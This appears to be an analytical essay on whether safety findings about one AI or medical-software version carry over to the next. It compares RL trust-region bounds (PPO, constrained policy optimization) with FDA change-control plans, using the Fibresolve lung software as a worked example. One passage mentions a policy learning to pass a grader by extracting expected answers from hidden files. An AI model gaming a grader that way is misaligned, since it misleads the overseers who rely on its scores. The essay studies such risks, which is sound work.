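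John Schulman and others introduced proximal policy optimization (PPO) in 2017, and it became the standard method for language models. It departs further from the theory that guarantees improvement. For each action in the records, PPO computes the ratio of the new probability to the old one. Once that ratio has moved too far in the direction training favours, typically outside 0.8 to 1.2, PPO "clips" it, which removes the incentive to move it further. Clipping doesn't pull the policy back, and it doesn't act on actions missing from the records. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) calls clipping a heuristic that replaces the explicit KL limit. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work showing that clipping fails to bound KL divergence.

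PPO's probability ratio can also be a poor guide to total change. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* compares two tokens. One rises from a probability of 0.0001 to 0.01, a ratio of 100, so PPO clips it even though little probability has moved. The other falls from 0.99 to 0.80, a ratio of 0.81, which PPO can leave unclipped even though the probability has fallen by 19 percentage points. The paper's method, DPPO, blocks an update when an estimate of the total variation or KL divergence at that token is too large. DPPO learned faster and more stably than PPO-style baselines.

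This change makes a finding about rare failures harder to carry over to the next model version. DPPO is designed to let a very unlikely token become a hundred times as likely, and if that token begins a harmful reply, a rare failure can become a hundred times as common. PPO discourages such a rise when the token appears in its training samples, though it cannot guarantee a limit.

Papers from 2026 still start from the 2015 theorem. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) restates it with the largest divergence in any state. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that the guarantee holds for KL divergence in either direction, then replaces the maximum with an average over a batch of training prompts to keep the problem tractable. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* proposes a smooth penalty that, unlike clipping, pushes a policy back once it has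 left the trust region. These methods control training better, but none checks the divergence on every input a model might receive.

### A limit on a separate cost

TRPO and PPO guard against a drop in only one quantity, the reward. Achiam and colleagues' constrained policy optimization adds separate costs, each with its own limit. For example, a robot might earn reward for speed and incur a cost of 1 for every step it spends in an unsafe area. The paper's theorem on these costs is the closest result in this literature to showing that a safety finding about one version carries over to the next.

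The theorem concerns an update from a current policy π to a new policy π′. The algorithm chooses π′, from a set that includes π, to have the highest surrogate reward under two conditions. The surrogate prediction of the cost must be at most the limit *d*, and the average KL divergence of π′ from π, over the states that π visits, must be at most δ. Then

J(π′) ≤ *d* + √(2δ) γ ε / (1 − γ)²

where J(π′) is the true average of the discounted total cost under the new policy. The quantity ε is the maximum, over all states, of the absolute value of the average cost advantage, with actions drawn from π′ and advantages calculated for π. With several costs, the same bound holds for each one, with its own limit and its own ε.

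This guarantee has the same form as the carry-over conclusion, an audited limit plus a stated loss. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the stated loss is again 1,400. A robot that spent every step in the unsafe area would incur a cost of only 100, so the guarantee rules nothing out. To reduce the loss to 1, δ would have to be about 0.000000005 nats. A useful guarantee is much easier to get for short tasks. With γ = 0.5, which means looking about two steps ahead, a δ of 0.01 gives a loss of 0.28.

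Achiam and colleagues also give a bound that holds for any two policies. It suits carry-over better because it does not depend on how the developer produced the second policy. The new cost is at most the old cost, plus the change that the surrogate predicts, plus 2γε/(1 − γ)² times the average total variation distance over the states the old policy visits. This multiplier is the *c* of the carry-over argument, and it equals 19,800 when γ = 0.99 and ε = 1. The bound accounts for new states that the policy reaches through its own actions, but not for outside changes, such as new users with different requests, because it assumes that both policies start from the same situations and that the same action has the same effects.

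Constrained policy optimization performed much better in experiments than the bounds suggest. Achiam and colleagues trained simulated robots to run in a circle wider than the area they were allowed in, and to collect apples while avoiding bombs. The method kept costs close to their limits throughout training, while a rival method often overshot or was too cautious. TRPO, which ignored the costs, exceeded the limits. The researchers also added a safety margin by including in the cost a predicted probability of soon entering an unsafe state, which made up for nearly all of the remaining error. They describe the result as approximately satisfying the constraints. Each task had a single cost that the simulator could measure at every step.

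### Written rewards and unwritten properties

A guarantee of improvement covers the reward function as written. If a grader gives full marks to a program that extracts the expected answer from hidden files, a policy that learns to write such programs has improved in the theorem's sense. Any property that appears in neither the reward function nor a cost function can get worse without breaking the guarantee.

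A developer could write the audited property as a cost if a program can check it at every step, as with "the robot stays inside this area". But many audit findings depend on experts who read transcripts and judge, for instance, whether a reply would really help someone build a weapon. To turn that judgement into a cost, the developer needs an automatic grader. The theorem's guarantee then applies to the grader's score, so it doesn't cover the finding in cases where the grader and the experts disagree.

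Even if the cost function is written perfectly, the limit applies to the average cost over runs, so it allows a rare disaster if enough other runs have low costs.

### Long replies and short tasks

When a language model writes a reply, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. Training usually scores the finished reply without discounting, which makes γ equal to 1 and C infinite. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* derives a version of the bound for replies of at most T tokens. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the total variation distance is at most α at every token, the surrogate's error is at most 2T(T − 1)α².

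Li and colleagues calculate that under a bound of this type, the error for a 4,096-token reply could be as large as 1,677 when the KL divergence is at most 0.0001 nats at every token and the best possible reply earns a reward of 1. They derive several tighter bounds, the best of which lowers this to 8.2, or to 4.1 if the total variation distances are also known. They call these bounds non-vacuous, but the surrogate would still have to predict a gain of more than four times the maximum reward to guarantee an improvement.

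Carrying a finding over to a new policy only requires a limit on the loss, which is easier to establish than a gain. In the example that yields 4.1, Li and colleagues assume that the two policies' distributions over whole replies are within a total variation distance of 0.05. This directly implies that the average reward changes by at most 0.05, so no surrogate is needed.

The surrogate helps when a task has few steps. Suppose a task has five steps, and at each one the successor's choices differ from the audited version's by a total variation distance of at most 0.01. The distance over the whole task is then at most 0.05, so the failure rate could rise by up to 5 percentage points. An auditor who kept the audit records could estimate the surrogate by reweighting them with both versions' action probabilities. If the surrogate's true value is no higher than the audited failure rate, the actual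 rise is at most 2 × 5 × 4 × 0.0001, or 0.4 percentage points. At the same distance per step, the surrogate no longer gives a tighter bound once tasks exceed about 50 steps.

However, the auditor must estimate the surrogate from a sample, by counting each recorded failure more or less heavily. If the audit recorded no failures, the estimated rise is zero for every possible successor, even a dangerous one. The method therefore suits common failures, because the records contain enough of them to reweight.

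### Evidence from language model training

The theorems guarantee little for updates as large as those used in practice, but trust regions may still work better than anyone can prove. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* tested this on a model of 1.5 billion weights and 1,460 mathematics problems that the model could already solve. Methods without a trust region collapsed during training, even though each step changed the weights very little, while DPPO reached nearly perfect scores. The collapse was caused by at most 0.5 per cent of updates, which sharply cut the probability of tokens to which the model had assigned a high probability. Blocking cuts of more than 0.5 in probability prevented the collapse, but blocking only cuts of more than 0.8 did not.

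Li and colleagues tried a stricter rule, which discards a whole reply from training if the KL divergence at any token exceeds a limit. A limit of 0.05 nats, 500 times the divergence in their worked example, stabilised the training of a model with 8 billion weights. They point out that the guarantee requires the limit to hold in every situation the model can reach, including those that training never sampled. If the rule discards many replies, the condition has clearly failed, but a low discard rate is only evidence that it holds. Both experiments measured scores on mathematics, so they show that a trust region can keep the trained skill from collapsing, but not how it affects safety.

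Many developers also penalise KL divergence from the original model, which stays fixed, whereas TRPO and PPO measure change from a reference that moves with each update. They do so because the reward often comes from another model trained to imitate human ratings, and that model is least reliable on text unlike its training examples. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this penalty can fail. It treats the reward as true usefulness plus an error. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than exponentially, and usefulness is not, some policies earn an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no KL divergence while being hardly more useful than the original model.

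For example, suppose a reply that the original model gives once in a million times receives a mistaken reward of 10,000. A new policy that gives this reply once in a thousand times raises its average reward by about 10, with a KL divergence of only 0.006 nats. If another reply has a reward of a million and an original probability of one in a billion, giving it once in 100,000 times produces the same gain with a divergence of about 0.00008 nats. With a heavy tail there is always a more extreme reply, so the divergence can shrink towards zero while the gain stays the same.

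Kwa and colleagues also proved that weakening the penalty can make the policy arbitrarily useful if error and usefulness are both light-tailed and unrelated to each other, and usefulness has no upper limit. The two reward models they tested looked light-tailed. Bounded rewards also avoid the problem, and much current training uses them, giving 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Their work matters here mainly because it shows that training itself can select for a rare reply. In the example, the mistaken reply becomes a thousand times as common, so if it is also harmful, a finding that the harm is very rare no longer holds.

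More encouraging evidence comes from research on forgetting, the loss of old abilities when a model learns a new task. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a language model of 3 billion weights on mathematics, science questions or tool use, then tested it on unrelated benchmarks. For the same gain on the new task, fine-tuning on example answers lowered the old scores, while reinforcement learning left them almost unchanged. KL divergence from the original model, measured only on prompts from the new task, predicted how far the old scores fell. A curve fitted to it explained 71 per cent of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96 per cent in a small image-recognition experiment. In the image-recognition experiment, total variation distance explained 80 per cent and measures of weight change at most 58 per cent.

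If this held generally, a developer could measure divergence on the training task and use it to predict the damage elsewhere. None of the theorems allows this prediction. To further support the causal claim, Shenfeld and colleagues constructed the set of correct labels closest in KL to the original model in the image experiment. Fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. They do not know why divergence on one task disrupts others, and they have not tested the largest models. Their benchmarks mostly measure knowledge and skill, so the result is weak evidence about refusals or honesty.

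In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting. Their tests of forgetting included two safety datasets. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on general knowledge questions, fine-tuning on another model's answers raised the target score by 11.1 percentage points but lowered the average on other tests by 38.5 points. Reinforcement learning raised the target score by 14.6 points and left scores on the other tests essentially unchanged.

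Chen and colleagues found that the link between KL divergence and forgetting did not always hold. Removing the KL penalty made little difference except when they trained Llama models to follow instructions. They attribute reinforcement learning's protection against forgetting to training on the model's own current replies, since fine-tuning also caused much less forgetting when they generated fresh replies from the model at the start of each pass through the data. A developer who wants to preserve old behaviour may therefore learn as much from how an update was trained as from its measured divergence. The reported drops in performance average the two safety datasets with tests of mathematics, knowledge and instruction following, so a 5-point fall on one safety test could move the average of five tests by only 1 point.

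## How medical device regulators authorise software changes in advance

Medical device regulators let a company change its software without a new review if the company has told them beforehand what it will change and which tests the new version must pass. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) calls this a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). The company still tests every new version rather than reusing the old results, but it relies on FDA's earlier judgement that any version made in the agreed way that passes the agreed tests is safe and effective enough to sell.

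### The ordinary rule

A company can bring a medical device to the US market by three main routes. High-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires the most evidence. For most other devices, the company files a 510(k), a submission showing that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The De Novo route is for lower-risk devices that have no equivalent on the market.

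Authorisation covers the device as FDA reviewed it. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) restates when later changes need a new submission. A device sold under a 510(k) needs one before any change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness, or any major change in its intended use. The threshold is lower for devices with premarket approval, which need a new submission for any change that affects safety or effectiveness unless an exception applies. The company can make smaller changes without a new submission and record them in its own files.

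This works fairly well for a new battery or a different plastic, because such changes are occasional and an engineer can usually tell which parts of the device they affect. But retraining a model on new data can alter its output for any patient, so even a routine improvement may need a submission. Companies responded by selling "locked" algorithms, which the trade news site Healthcare Dive describes as unable to adapt or change over time.

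Locking software also has risks. Khan and Saeed (2026), in *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, note that software for reading scans and tissue slides typically loses accuracy on equipment and patients unlike those it was trained on. A hospital that buys a new scanner may therefore get worse results from unchanged software, while the company has a better version that it cannot yet release.

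### From discussion paper to statute

FDA proposed the PCCP in a discussion paper in April 2019 and committed to developing the idea in an action plan in January 2021. It began authorising plans before it had finished the policy. According to the law firm Covington's briefing *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026), the policy emerged by precedent as FDA authorised the first plans.

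On 29 December 2022, Congress created a clear legal basis for authorising device changes in advance by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A change that would otherwise need a new 510(k) or a supplement to a premarket approval does not need one if it is consistent with a plan that FDA has cleared or approved. FDA may require a plan to include performance requirements, labelling for safe use as the device changes, and a duty to notify if the device does not work as intended under the plan. In the webinar *Final Guidance* (2025), FDA staff explained that section 515C covers every type of device. They also stressed that plans are optional, so a company can continue to file a submission for each significant change.

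FDA published draft guidance for machine learning devices in April 2023 and the final version on 4 December 2024. The final version covers all AI-enabled devices but otherwise stays close to the draft, according to *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025), a commentary by a device regulation specialist. A separate draft from August 2024 would extend the approach to devices without AI. HLC's *AI as health care* lists finishing that draft among FDA's priorities for 2026.

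The current version of the AI guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which FDA reissued in August 2025. The changes seem to have been political rather than technical. The trade newsletter *RA/QA News Roll* (The FDA Group, 2025) reports that FDA removed references to the Biden administration's AI policy. The December text had taken its definitions of AI and machine learning from President Biden's 2023 executive order and had cited the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*. The law firm Ballard Spahr's (2025) summary of the August text describes the same procedure as the December text for deciding whether a change fits the plan, and the same consequences for breaking the plan.

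### What a plan contains

A company submits its plan together with the device, and FDA authorises both at once. The plan has three parts.

The first part, the description of modifications, lists each change the company intends to make, the reason for it, and the performance the changed device should reach. FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes, each of which the company can test. The company must also say roughly how often it will update the device, whether people or software will make the updates, and whether every customer will get the same version. A hospital might instead receive a version tuned to its own patients. FDA is willing to consider updates that software makes automatically, but it suggests that companies limit how far such updates can go.

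The modification protocol explains how the company will make and test each change. It covers four subjects:

- Data management includes where new data will come from, how experts will establish the correct answer for each case, and how the company will keep test data away from the people developing the model.
- Retraining practices include which parts of the model may change and what will trigger retraining, such as a certain quantity of new data or signs that incoming data have shifted.
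- Performance evaluation includes the study design, the measures, the statistical tests and the acceptance criteria, all fixed in advance.
- Update procedures include how the company will install the new version, tell users what has changed and watch for problems afterwards. FDA also asks whether there is a plan for going back to the previous version.

The protocol must commit the company to recording any failed evaluation that it cannot resolve, and to abandoning the change. However, the company may run the test again if an investigation traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan. The company carries out that investigation itself, so a company determined to pass could misuse this exception.

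The third part, the impact assessment, weighs the benefits and risks of each change relative to the unmodified device and explains how the tests will control those risks. It must also cover how the changes affect one another and their combined effect. Two changes that are harmless separately might be harmful together, for instance if one makes a model more sensitive to faint shadows and the other lets it accept blurrier images.

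One stated goal of the protocol is for the company to produce and keep on file the same information it would otherwise have sent to FDA. A company with a PCCP therefore still needs evidence for each change, but it doesn't have to wait for a review. The drawback is that nobody at FDA reads the evidence before the new version reaches patients.

### Which changes qualify

A planned change must be intended to maintain or improve the device's safety or effectiveness, and must not change its intended use. The FDA gives three types of change that may be suitable. A company may retrain the model on new data of the same kind to improve its measured performance. It may extend the device to new sources of input, such as another manufacturer's scanner, or make limited additions to the inputs, such as the patient's age. It may also adapt the device for a particular group within the population it already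 serves, once there is enough data on that group.

Most changes to the indications for use, which state the condition and patients a device is for, are unsuitable for advance authorisation because FDA finds it hard to judge beforehand whether the device would still be safe and effective. A change that FDA would accept in advance for one device may also be too risky for another.

When the company has a new version ready, it checks whether the plan lists the change and whether it followed the protocol in making and testing it. If so, it documents the change and releases the version. Otherwise, the ordinary rule applies, and the company usually needs to make a new submission. Changing the plan itself generally requires a submission too.

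If a company departs from its authorised plan, the device generally becomes "adulterated" and "misbranded" under the statute. Selling it across state lines is then illegal, and FDA can seize it or ask a court for an injunction. Deciding against a planned change, or sending FDA a full submission instead of using the plan, does not count as a departure.

### A patient monitor

The guidance uses six hypothetical devices to show where the boundary lies. One is software for intensive care units that reads signals such as heart rhythm and blood pressure and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Its maker wants to retrain the model to reduce false alarms. The plan requires the retrained version to produce significantly fewer false alarms. Its sensitivity, the share of real episodes it catches, may fall below the original device's by no more than a set amount, called the non-inferiority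 margin.

FDA leaves the numbers blank, so suppose the original monitor catches 90 per cent of episodes and the margin is 3 percentage points. The retrained model catches 89 per cent, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from a loss of 2.5 points to a gain of 0.5. The largest loss in that interval is within the margin, so the new version passes if it has also reduced false alarms. With fewer test patients, the interval around the same 1-point loss might extend to a loss of 4 points, and the version would fail because the data could not rule out a loss greater than 3 points. This gives the company a reason to test enough patients.

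In FDA's first scenario, the retrained model meets both criteria. The company updates the labelling, tells users and releases the new version without a submission.

The second scenario starts with the same kind of retraining, and the new model has the same sensitivity and false alarm rate as the old one. But the company notices that the new model can predict instability before it begins, which the old one could not do, and wants to advertise this. The plan does not mention prediction or include a method for testing it, so the company needs a new submission.

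This example is particularly relevant to general-purpose AI because an ordinary update has produced an ability that nobody planned, and the two measures in the plan did not reveal it. The company tells FDA about the ability because it wants to claim it as a benefit. Companies have no such incentive to look for new abilities that are dangerous.

A planned change can also require a new submission if the company changes the test method. In another of FDA's examples, the plan for software that recommends ventilator settings allows retraining for patients with a particular condition. The company retrains the software for those patients, but has to establish the correct answers for its test cases in a different way from the one in the protocol. It needs a new submission because FDA had agreed to the change only if the company tested it as the protocol specified.

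### Fibresolve version 2

Fibresolve shows how much a company can change under a plan. The software helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. The disease is hard to tell from more than 200 other lung diseases, and doctors sometimes have to remove a piece of lung to be sure. FDA authorised version 1 by the De Novo route in 2024, together with a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes the update to version 2 and compares the two versions.

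Version 1 analyses only a chest CT scan, using a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbouring regions of an image. Version 2 keeps that network and adds a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the scan directly. The transformer also takes in the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. Version 2 combines the two networks' outputs. If the extra patient data are missing, it falls back on version 1.

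This is a large change in terms of components, because the new network has different weights, a different architecture and inputs that the old one did not receive. The change still fits the categories in FDA's guidance, which allow limited new inputs and, with a justification, changes of architecture.

The researchers tested both versions on the same 300 patients from two US centres, the group whose results had supported version 1's authorisation. A panel of specialists had made each diagnosis, with surgical tissue available in 94.7 per cent of cases, and 83 of the patients had the disease. Sensitivity is the share of those 83 whom the software flagged, and specificity is the share of the other 217 whom it did not flag. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

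| Patients | Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 300 | Sensitivity | 41.0% (34 of 83) | 44.6% (37 of 83) |
| All 300 | Specificity | 86.6% (188 of 217) | 88.0% (191 of 217) |
| 137 with thin-slice scans | Sensitivity | 55.0% (22 of 40) | 57.5% (23 of 40) |
| 137 with thin-slice scans | Specificity | 82.5% (80 of 97) | 84.5% (82 of 97) |

The two versions gave the same answer for 290 of 300 patients (96.7 per cent). This slightly overstates how alike the models are, because 29 patients lacked a vital capacity measurement and version 2 used version 1 for them. Among the other 271, the versions agreed on 261 (96.3 per cent). Version 2 was right in 8 of the 10 disagreements and version 1 in 2. If neither version were better, a split at least that uneven would still occur about 11 per cent of the time, so the improvement could be due to chance. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues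 call the improvement modest and not statistically significant.

But the plan required only that version 2 meet the original targets, a sensitivity above 30 per cent and a specificity above 80 per cent, and be no more than 10 percentage points worse than version 1 on either measure. The estimated gain was 3.6 points in sensitivity (95 per cent interval from a loss of 1.2 to a gain of 9.1) and 1.4 points in specificity (from a loss of 0.5 to a gain of 3.7). Version 2 passed easily on both measures. Because both versions were tested on the same patients, the interval for the difference in sensitivity is only half as wide as the interval for version 1's sensitivity alone (31.0 to 51.7 per cent).

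The 10-point margin is generous. If sensitivity fell from 41 to 31 per cent, the new version would miss about a quarter of the patients whom version 1 had found. The company fixed the margin in advance, so it could not choose one to suit the result, but it based the margin on the lower end of the confidence interval for version 1's performance. Under this method, the less precisely a company measures its first version, the wider the interval and the more performance a successor may lose. A margin based on how many missed diagnoses doctors would tolerate would avoid this problem.

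The evidence is also limited for some important patient groups. The software is intended for thin-slice scans, but on those scans the gain in sensitivity came from a single patient. Among people whose lungs still worked fairly well, both versions found only 11.8 per cent of cases, so the new inputs did not help detect early disease. The company's protocol called for checks that version 2 was no worse in subgroups, but the paper describes its subgroup results as exploratory and too imprecise to support claims about any one group.

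The paper's author affiliations include IMVARIA, which makes Fibresolve and treats the model's full design and training procedure as proprietary, so outsiders cannot rebuild the model or repeat the test. PCCPs are meant to have the maker do the testing, but this means the best public example of a successful plan comes from people with an interest in its success.

### Uptake and criticism

*Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 1,247 AI devices that FDA had authorised by July 2025, up from fewer than 100 in 2018. This total includes devices with and without a PCCP, so it does not show how many companies use them. FDA recommends that the public summary of each authorisation describe any PCCP, so researchers could count the plans by having a language model read the summaries, as Li, He and colleagues did to extract other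 details.

A plan starts from the original evidence, and their findings help show how strong that evidence is. Only about 10 per cent of summaries described a prospective study, which enrols patients and follows them forward instead of using old records. The share that mentioned testing at more than one site rose from 20 per cent to over 50 per cent. A plan that holds later versions to the first version's performance gives less assurance if the company tested the first version on old records from a single hospital.

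Most published criticism has come from people who help companies through the process, and it concerns inconvenience more than safety. Baumhardt regrets that a company cannot establish a plan through a Special 510(k), a quicker submission for changes to its own device. The final guidance does let a company use this route to modify an existing plan if well-established methods can evaluate the change. Baumhardt also thinks much of the guidance is misplaced, because it gives general advice on designing AI that developers would expect to find in FDA's separate guidance on the whole life of a device.

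Another complaint concerns FDA's discretion to refuse a plan if a company has a poor record of following the quality system rules, which govern how companies design, make and document devices. Baumhardt wonders how readily FDA will use it. FDA answers in the guidance that following these rules is essential to carrying out a plan properly, and that failing to follow them could put patients at serious risk. This seems right. When nobody reviews a new version before release, the regulator relies on the company's own procedures, and it has little reason to trust a company that has often failed to follow the rules.

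Companies also asked for more types of permitted change, more examples and clearer instructions on monitoring devices after release. In response, FDA added types of modification and clarified several other points. It did not give companies general permission to improve their models, and each change must still be specific enough to test.

### Britain, Canada and the European Union

FDA, Health Canada and Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency have agreed five guiding principles for these plans, first published in October 2023, although Medmarc's *FDA Guidance on AI Medical Devices*, an insurer's summary, dates them to August 2025. A plan should be focused and bounded, covering specific changes within stated limits. It should also be based on risk, supported by evidence and transparent to users. The fifth principle is that companies should manage a device over its whole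 life rather than only at approval. The principles guide regulators and companies but do not by themselves authorise anyone to skip a submission.

The European Union's AI Act applies the same idea to high-risk AI systems. Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a product meets the legal requirements, whenever a system undergoes a "substantial modification". For systems that continue to learn after they go on sale, a change does not count as substantial if the provider had already decided on it at the time of the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. The Act's general definition of a substantial modification covers only changes that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, so planned updates to systems that do not learn in use can also avoid a new assessment.

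Much medical AI is in the Act's high-risk category. Khan and Saeed explain that this includes AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, if EU product law requires an outside body to assess the device. The Act lets companies show compliance through existing assessment procedures for medical devices, so the body that assesses a device would also assess a planned change to it.

Article 43(4) is already law, but companies cannot yet rely on it for medical devices because the high-risk rules for regulated products have not started to apply. The original Act set a start date of 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, to postpone this to 2 August 2028 at the latest. The EU adopted it in 2026 as Regulation 2026/1744. The regulation also allows the Commission, under certain conditions, to limit particular AI Act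 requirements where product law already gives equivalent protection, so the details for medical devices could still change.

The European text is much shorter than the American guidance. It requires a description of the planned changes and of the technical measures that will keep the system compliant, but it does not set out a protocol with acceptance criteria and statistical tests. Regulators and standards bodies will have to decide how precise the description must be. If a provider could describe a change as "periodic retraining to improve accuracy", the exception would cover almost any update.

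### Devices built on someone else's model

All these arrangements assume that the company selling the device decides when and how its model changes, which is no longer always true. A company may build a medical product on another developer's general-purpose language model. Khan and Saeed point out that the developer can retrain the model and alter the product's clinical behaviour without any action by the hospital that uses it. The device company cannot describe such a change in advance because it does not know what the developer will do, and it may not learn afterwards what data or training methods the developer used.

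FDA raised this problem on 18 August 2026 in a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), FDA's paper considers changes made by a foundation model's developer as well as those made by the device company. The possible responses range from a note in the company's own quality records to FDA authorisation before each change, with predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) as one option in between.

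FDA has not chosen among these options. The paper asks 26 questions and is neither draft nor final guidance, as Lenz (2026) emphasises in *Regulating a Moving Target*. The agency took comments until 19 October (FDA, 2026), and Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years.

Until then, a device company could ask the developer to keep one version of the model available, and move to the next only after running its own tests. Under a PCCP, the planned change might then be "replace the underlying model with a successor that passes these tests". This would be similar to the skin lesion software example in FDA's guidance, where the maker may add new smartphones if their cameras meet a minimum specification and the software performs as well on them. But the relevant properties of a camera, such as resolution and colour accuracy, fit on a short list, while a language model can differ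 from its predecessor in ways that no one thought to specify. The device company would have to write tests for a medical task without knowing which of the model's other behaviours had changed.

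## What the two approaches limit and what they leave open

Trust regions and PCCPs both let people rely on an earlier judgement for a later version, but they can lead to different conclusions about the same update. Fibresolve version 2 easily passed its PCCP test, but a divergence limit loose enough to admit version 2 could not have shown that the update was acceptable.

| | Trust region | PCCP |
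|---|---|---|
| What it limits | The difference between the old and new policies' action probabilities | The kinds of change a company may make, and how low performance may fall |
| Source of assurance | A theorem for very small steps, and experience for the steps used in practice | A test of the finished successor against correct answers |
| Inputs covered | Mostly situations that the old policy visited | Patients like those in the test set |
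| Who checks | The training software | The company, under a plan that FDA has reviewed |
| What follows a breach | The software may shorten the step or discard the data, but nobody outside need know | The company must abandon the change. If it sells the device anyway, FDA can seize it or seek an injunction |

Where a trust-region theorem applies, it gives assurance before anyone has run the successor, whereas a PCCP gives none until the company has built and tested the new version. Testing takes less work if the company already has suitable cases. In the Fibresolve cohort, the median time from first assessment to final diagnosis was 213 days, according to Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues, and the company could reuse those diagnoses to test version 2. But a test on reused cases doesn't measure how version 2 performs on new kinds of patients.

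The records date from 2005 to 2018, and 85.7 per cent of the 300 patients were White. Neither a PCCP test of this kind nor a trust region covers inputs designed to cause a failure. This gap matters less for lung scans than for a chatbot, whose users can try thousands of wordings.

Only the PCCP has legal force. When a company later files a submission for some other change, FDA does not intend to re-examine updates the company already made under the plan. The threat of seizure therefore has to deter companies from releasing a version that failed. A developer who loosens a trust region during training faces no such penalty.

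### A divergence limit on Fibresolve

Fibresolve gives each patient a yes or a no, so the total variation distance between its two versions is 0 for a patient when they agree and 1 when they disagree. They disagreed on 10 of the 300 patients, for an average distance of 0.033.

An auditor who knew only this figure and version 1's results could not have ruled out the worst case for sensitivity, in which all 10 changes were new misses among the 83 patients with the disease. Version 2 would then have found the disease in 24 of these patients instead of 34. Sensitivity would have fallen by 12 points, from 41.0 to 28.9 per cent, which is beyond the 10-point margin and below the plan's minimum of 30 per cent.

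If all 10 changes had instead been false alarms among the other 217 patients, specificity would have fallen by only 4.6 points, to 82.0 per cent. That drop is within the margin, but 82.0 per cent is too close to the 80 per cent target for the plan's statistical test to confirm that version 2 exceeded it.

The same divergence allows a larger fall in sensitivity because only 27.7 per cent of the patients had the disease. A group's failure rate can rise by at most the overall divergence divided by the group's share of the inputs. Here the limit is 0.033 divided by 0.277, or 0.12. If only 3 per cent of the patients had had the disease, version 2 could have missed every case with the same divergence.

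A stricter limit of at most 8 changed outputs in 300 could have guaranteed the margin, because the measured fall in sensitivity could not then have exceeded 9.6 points. But version 2 changed 10 outputs, so it would have failed this limit even though it was probably a slight improvement.

An auditor also has to compare the versions patient by patient. The published percentages imply that each version flagged 63 of the 300 patients, but five patients gained a flag and five lost one between versions. Comparing only the share of patients flagged would have missed these changes.

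Comparison with the correct diagnoses showed that 8 of the 10 changes were corrections and 2 were new errors. The correct diagnoses for the other 290 patients had no bearing on which version was right more often, because the versions were either both right or both wrong on each of those patients. A measure of divergence can therefore reduce the work of a labelled test (one with known correct answers) by identifying which cases experts should examine. It does not show how good either version is, because it counts shared errors as agreement. Both versions missed at least 44 of the 83 patients with the disease, and those shared misses were counted this way.

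### Room for improvement and the need for correct answers

A divergence limit needs no correct answers, but it restricts improvement as much as deterioration. The theorem by Achiam and colleagues bounds the change in a policy's results from above as well as below. For Fibresolve, a perfect successor would have to correct version 1's 49 missed cases and 29 false alarms. These corrections would change 78 of 300 outputs, or 26 per cent, so a limit of 3.3 per cent would rule out such a successor.

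A performance floor would accept the perfect successor, but it can also accept large changes that some patients would have reason to object to. Suppose a new version misses 12 of the 34 patients whom version 1 found, about a third, and finds 12 others instead. Its sensitivity is still 41.0 per cent, and by an approximate calculation it would just pass the plan's one-sided test of whether sensitivity had fallen by 10 points. A patient-by-patient divergence limit would detect the change, because 24 outputs differ.

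Such swaps are most worrying when the people who get worse results share a characteristic. Britain's medical device regulator, the MHRA, held a workshop in February 2026 on how to manage changes to medical AI. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop*, which reports the discussion but does not set policy, describes software from DeepX AI that helps pharmacies assess skin lesions for possible cancer. Participants worried that a model trained mainly on lighter skin might do worse on darker skin without this showing in the average score. A plan can require a separate minimum score for each group, but the company then needs enough correctly diagnosed patients in every group to check this.

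A floor also requires agreement about what the device is for, because without it nobody can say which outputs count as errors. Sensitivity and specificity are the right measures for Fibresolve because it is meant to help doctors recognise one disease.

### General-purpose models

A PCCP loses one of its main controls when applied to a general-purpose language model. FDA requires planned changes to stay within a device's intended use, but a general assistant's intended use is so broad that almost any change falls within it. Medical products can have this problem too. Participants in the MHRA workshop worried that a broad description, such as one covering "all patients", makes it hard to tell when a change has taken a device beyond its original purpose.

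The lack of a complete test is a more serious obstacle. Fibresolve can be wrong in two ways, missing the disease or reporting it when it is absent, and the plan has a measure for each. A language assistant can give bad medical advice, invent a legal case, delete a user's files or help someone write malware, and no list of such failures is complete.

The list of areas to test grows quickly, as FDA's thinking about medical devices that use generative AI shows. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a consultancy's account of the agency's August paper, lists ten areas that a benchmark for these devices might cover, including recognising emergencies, calculating doses, staying within the device's scope and communicating clearly. A general assistant would also need tests for its non-medical uses, and for dangerous abilities that none of its intended uses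 require.

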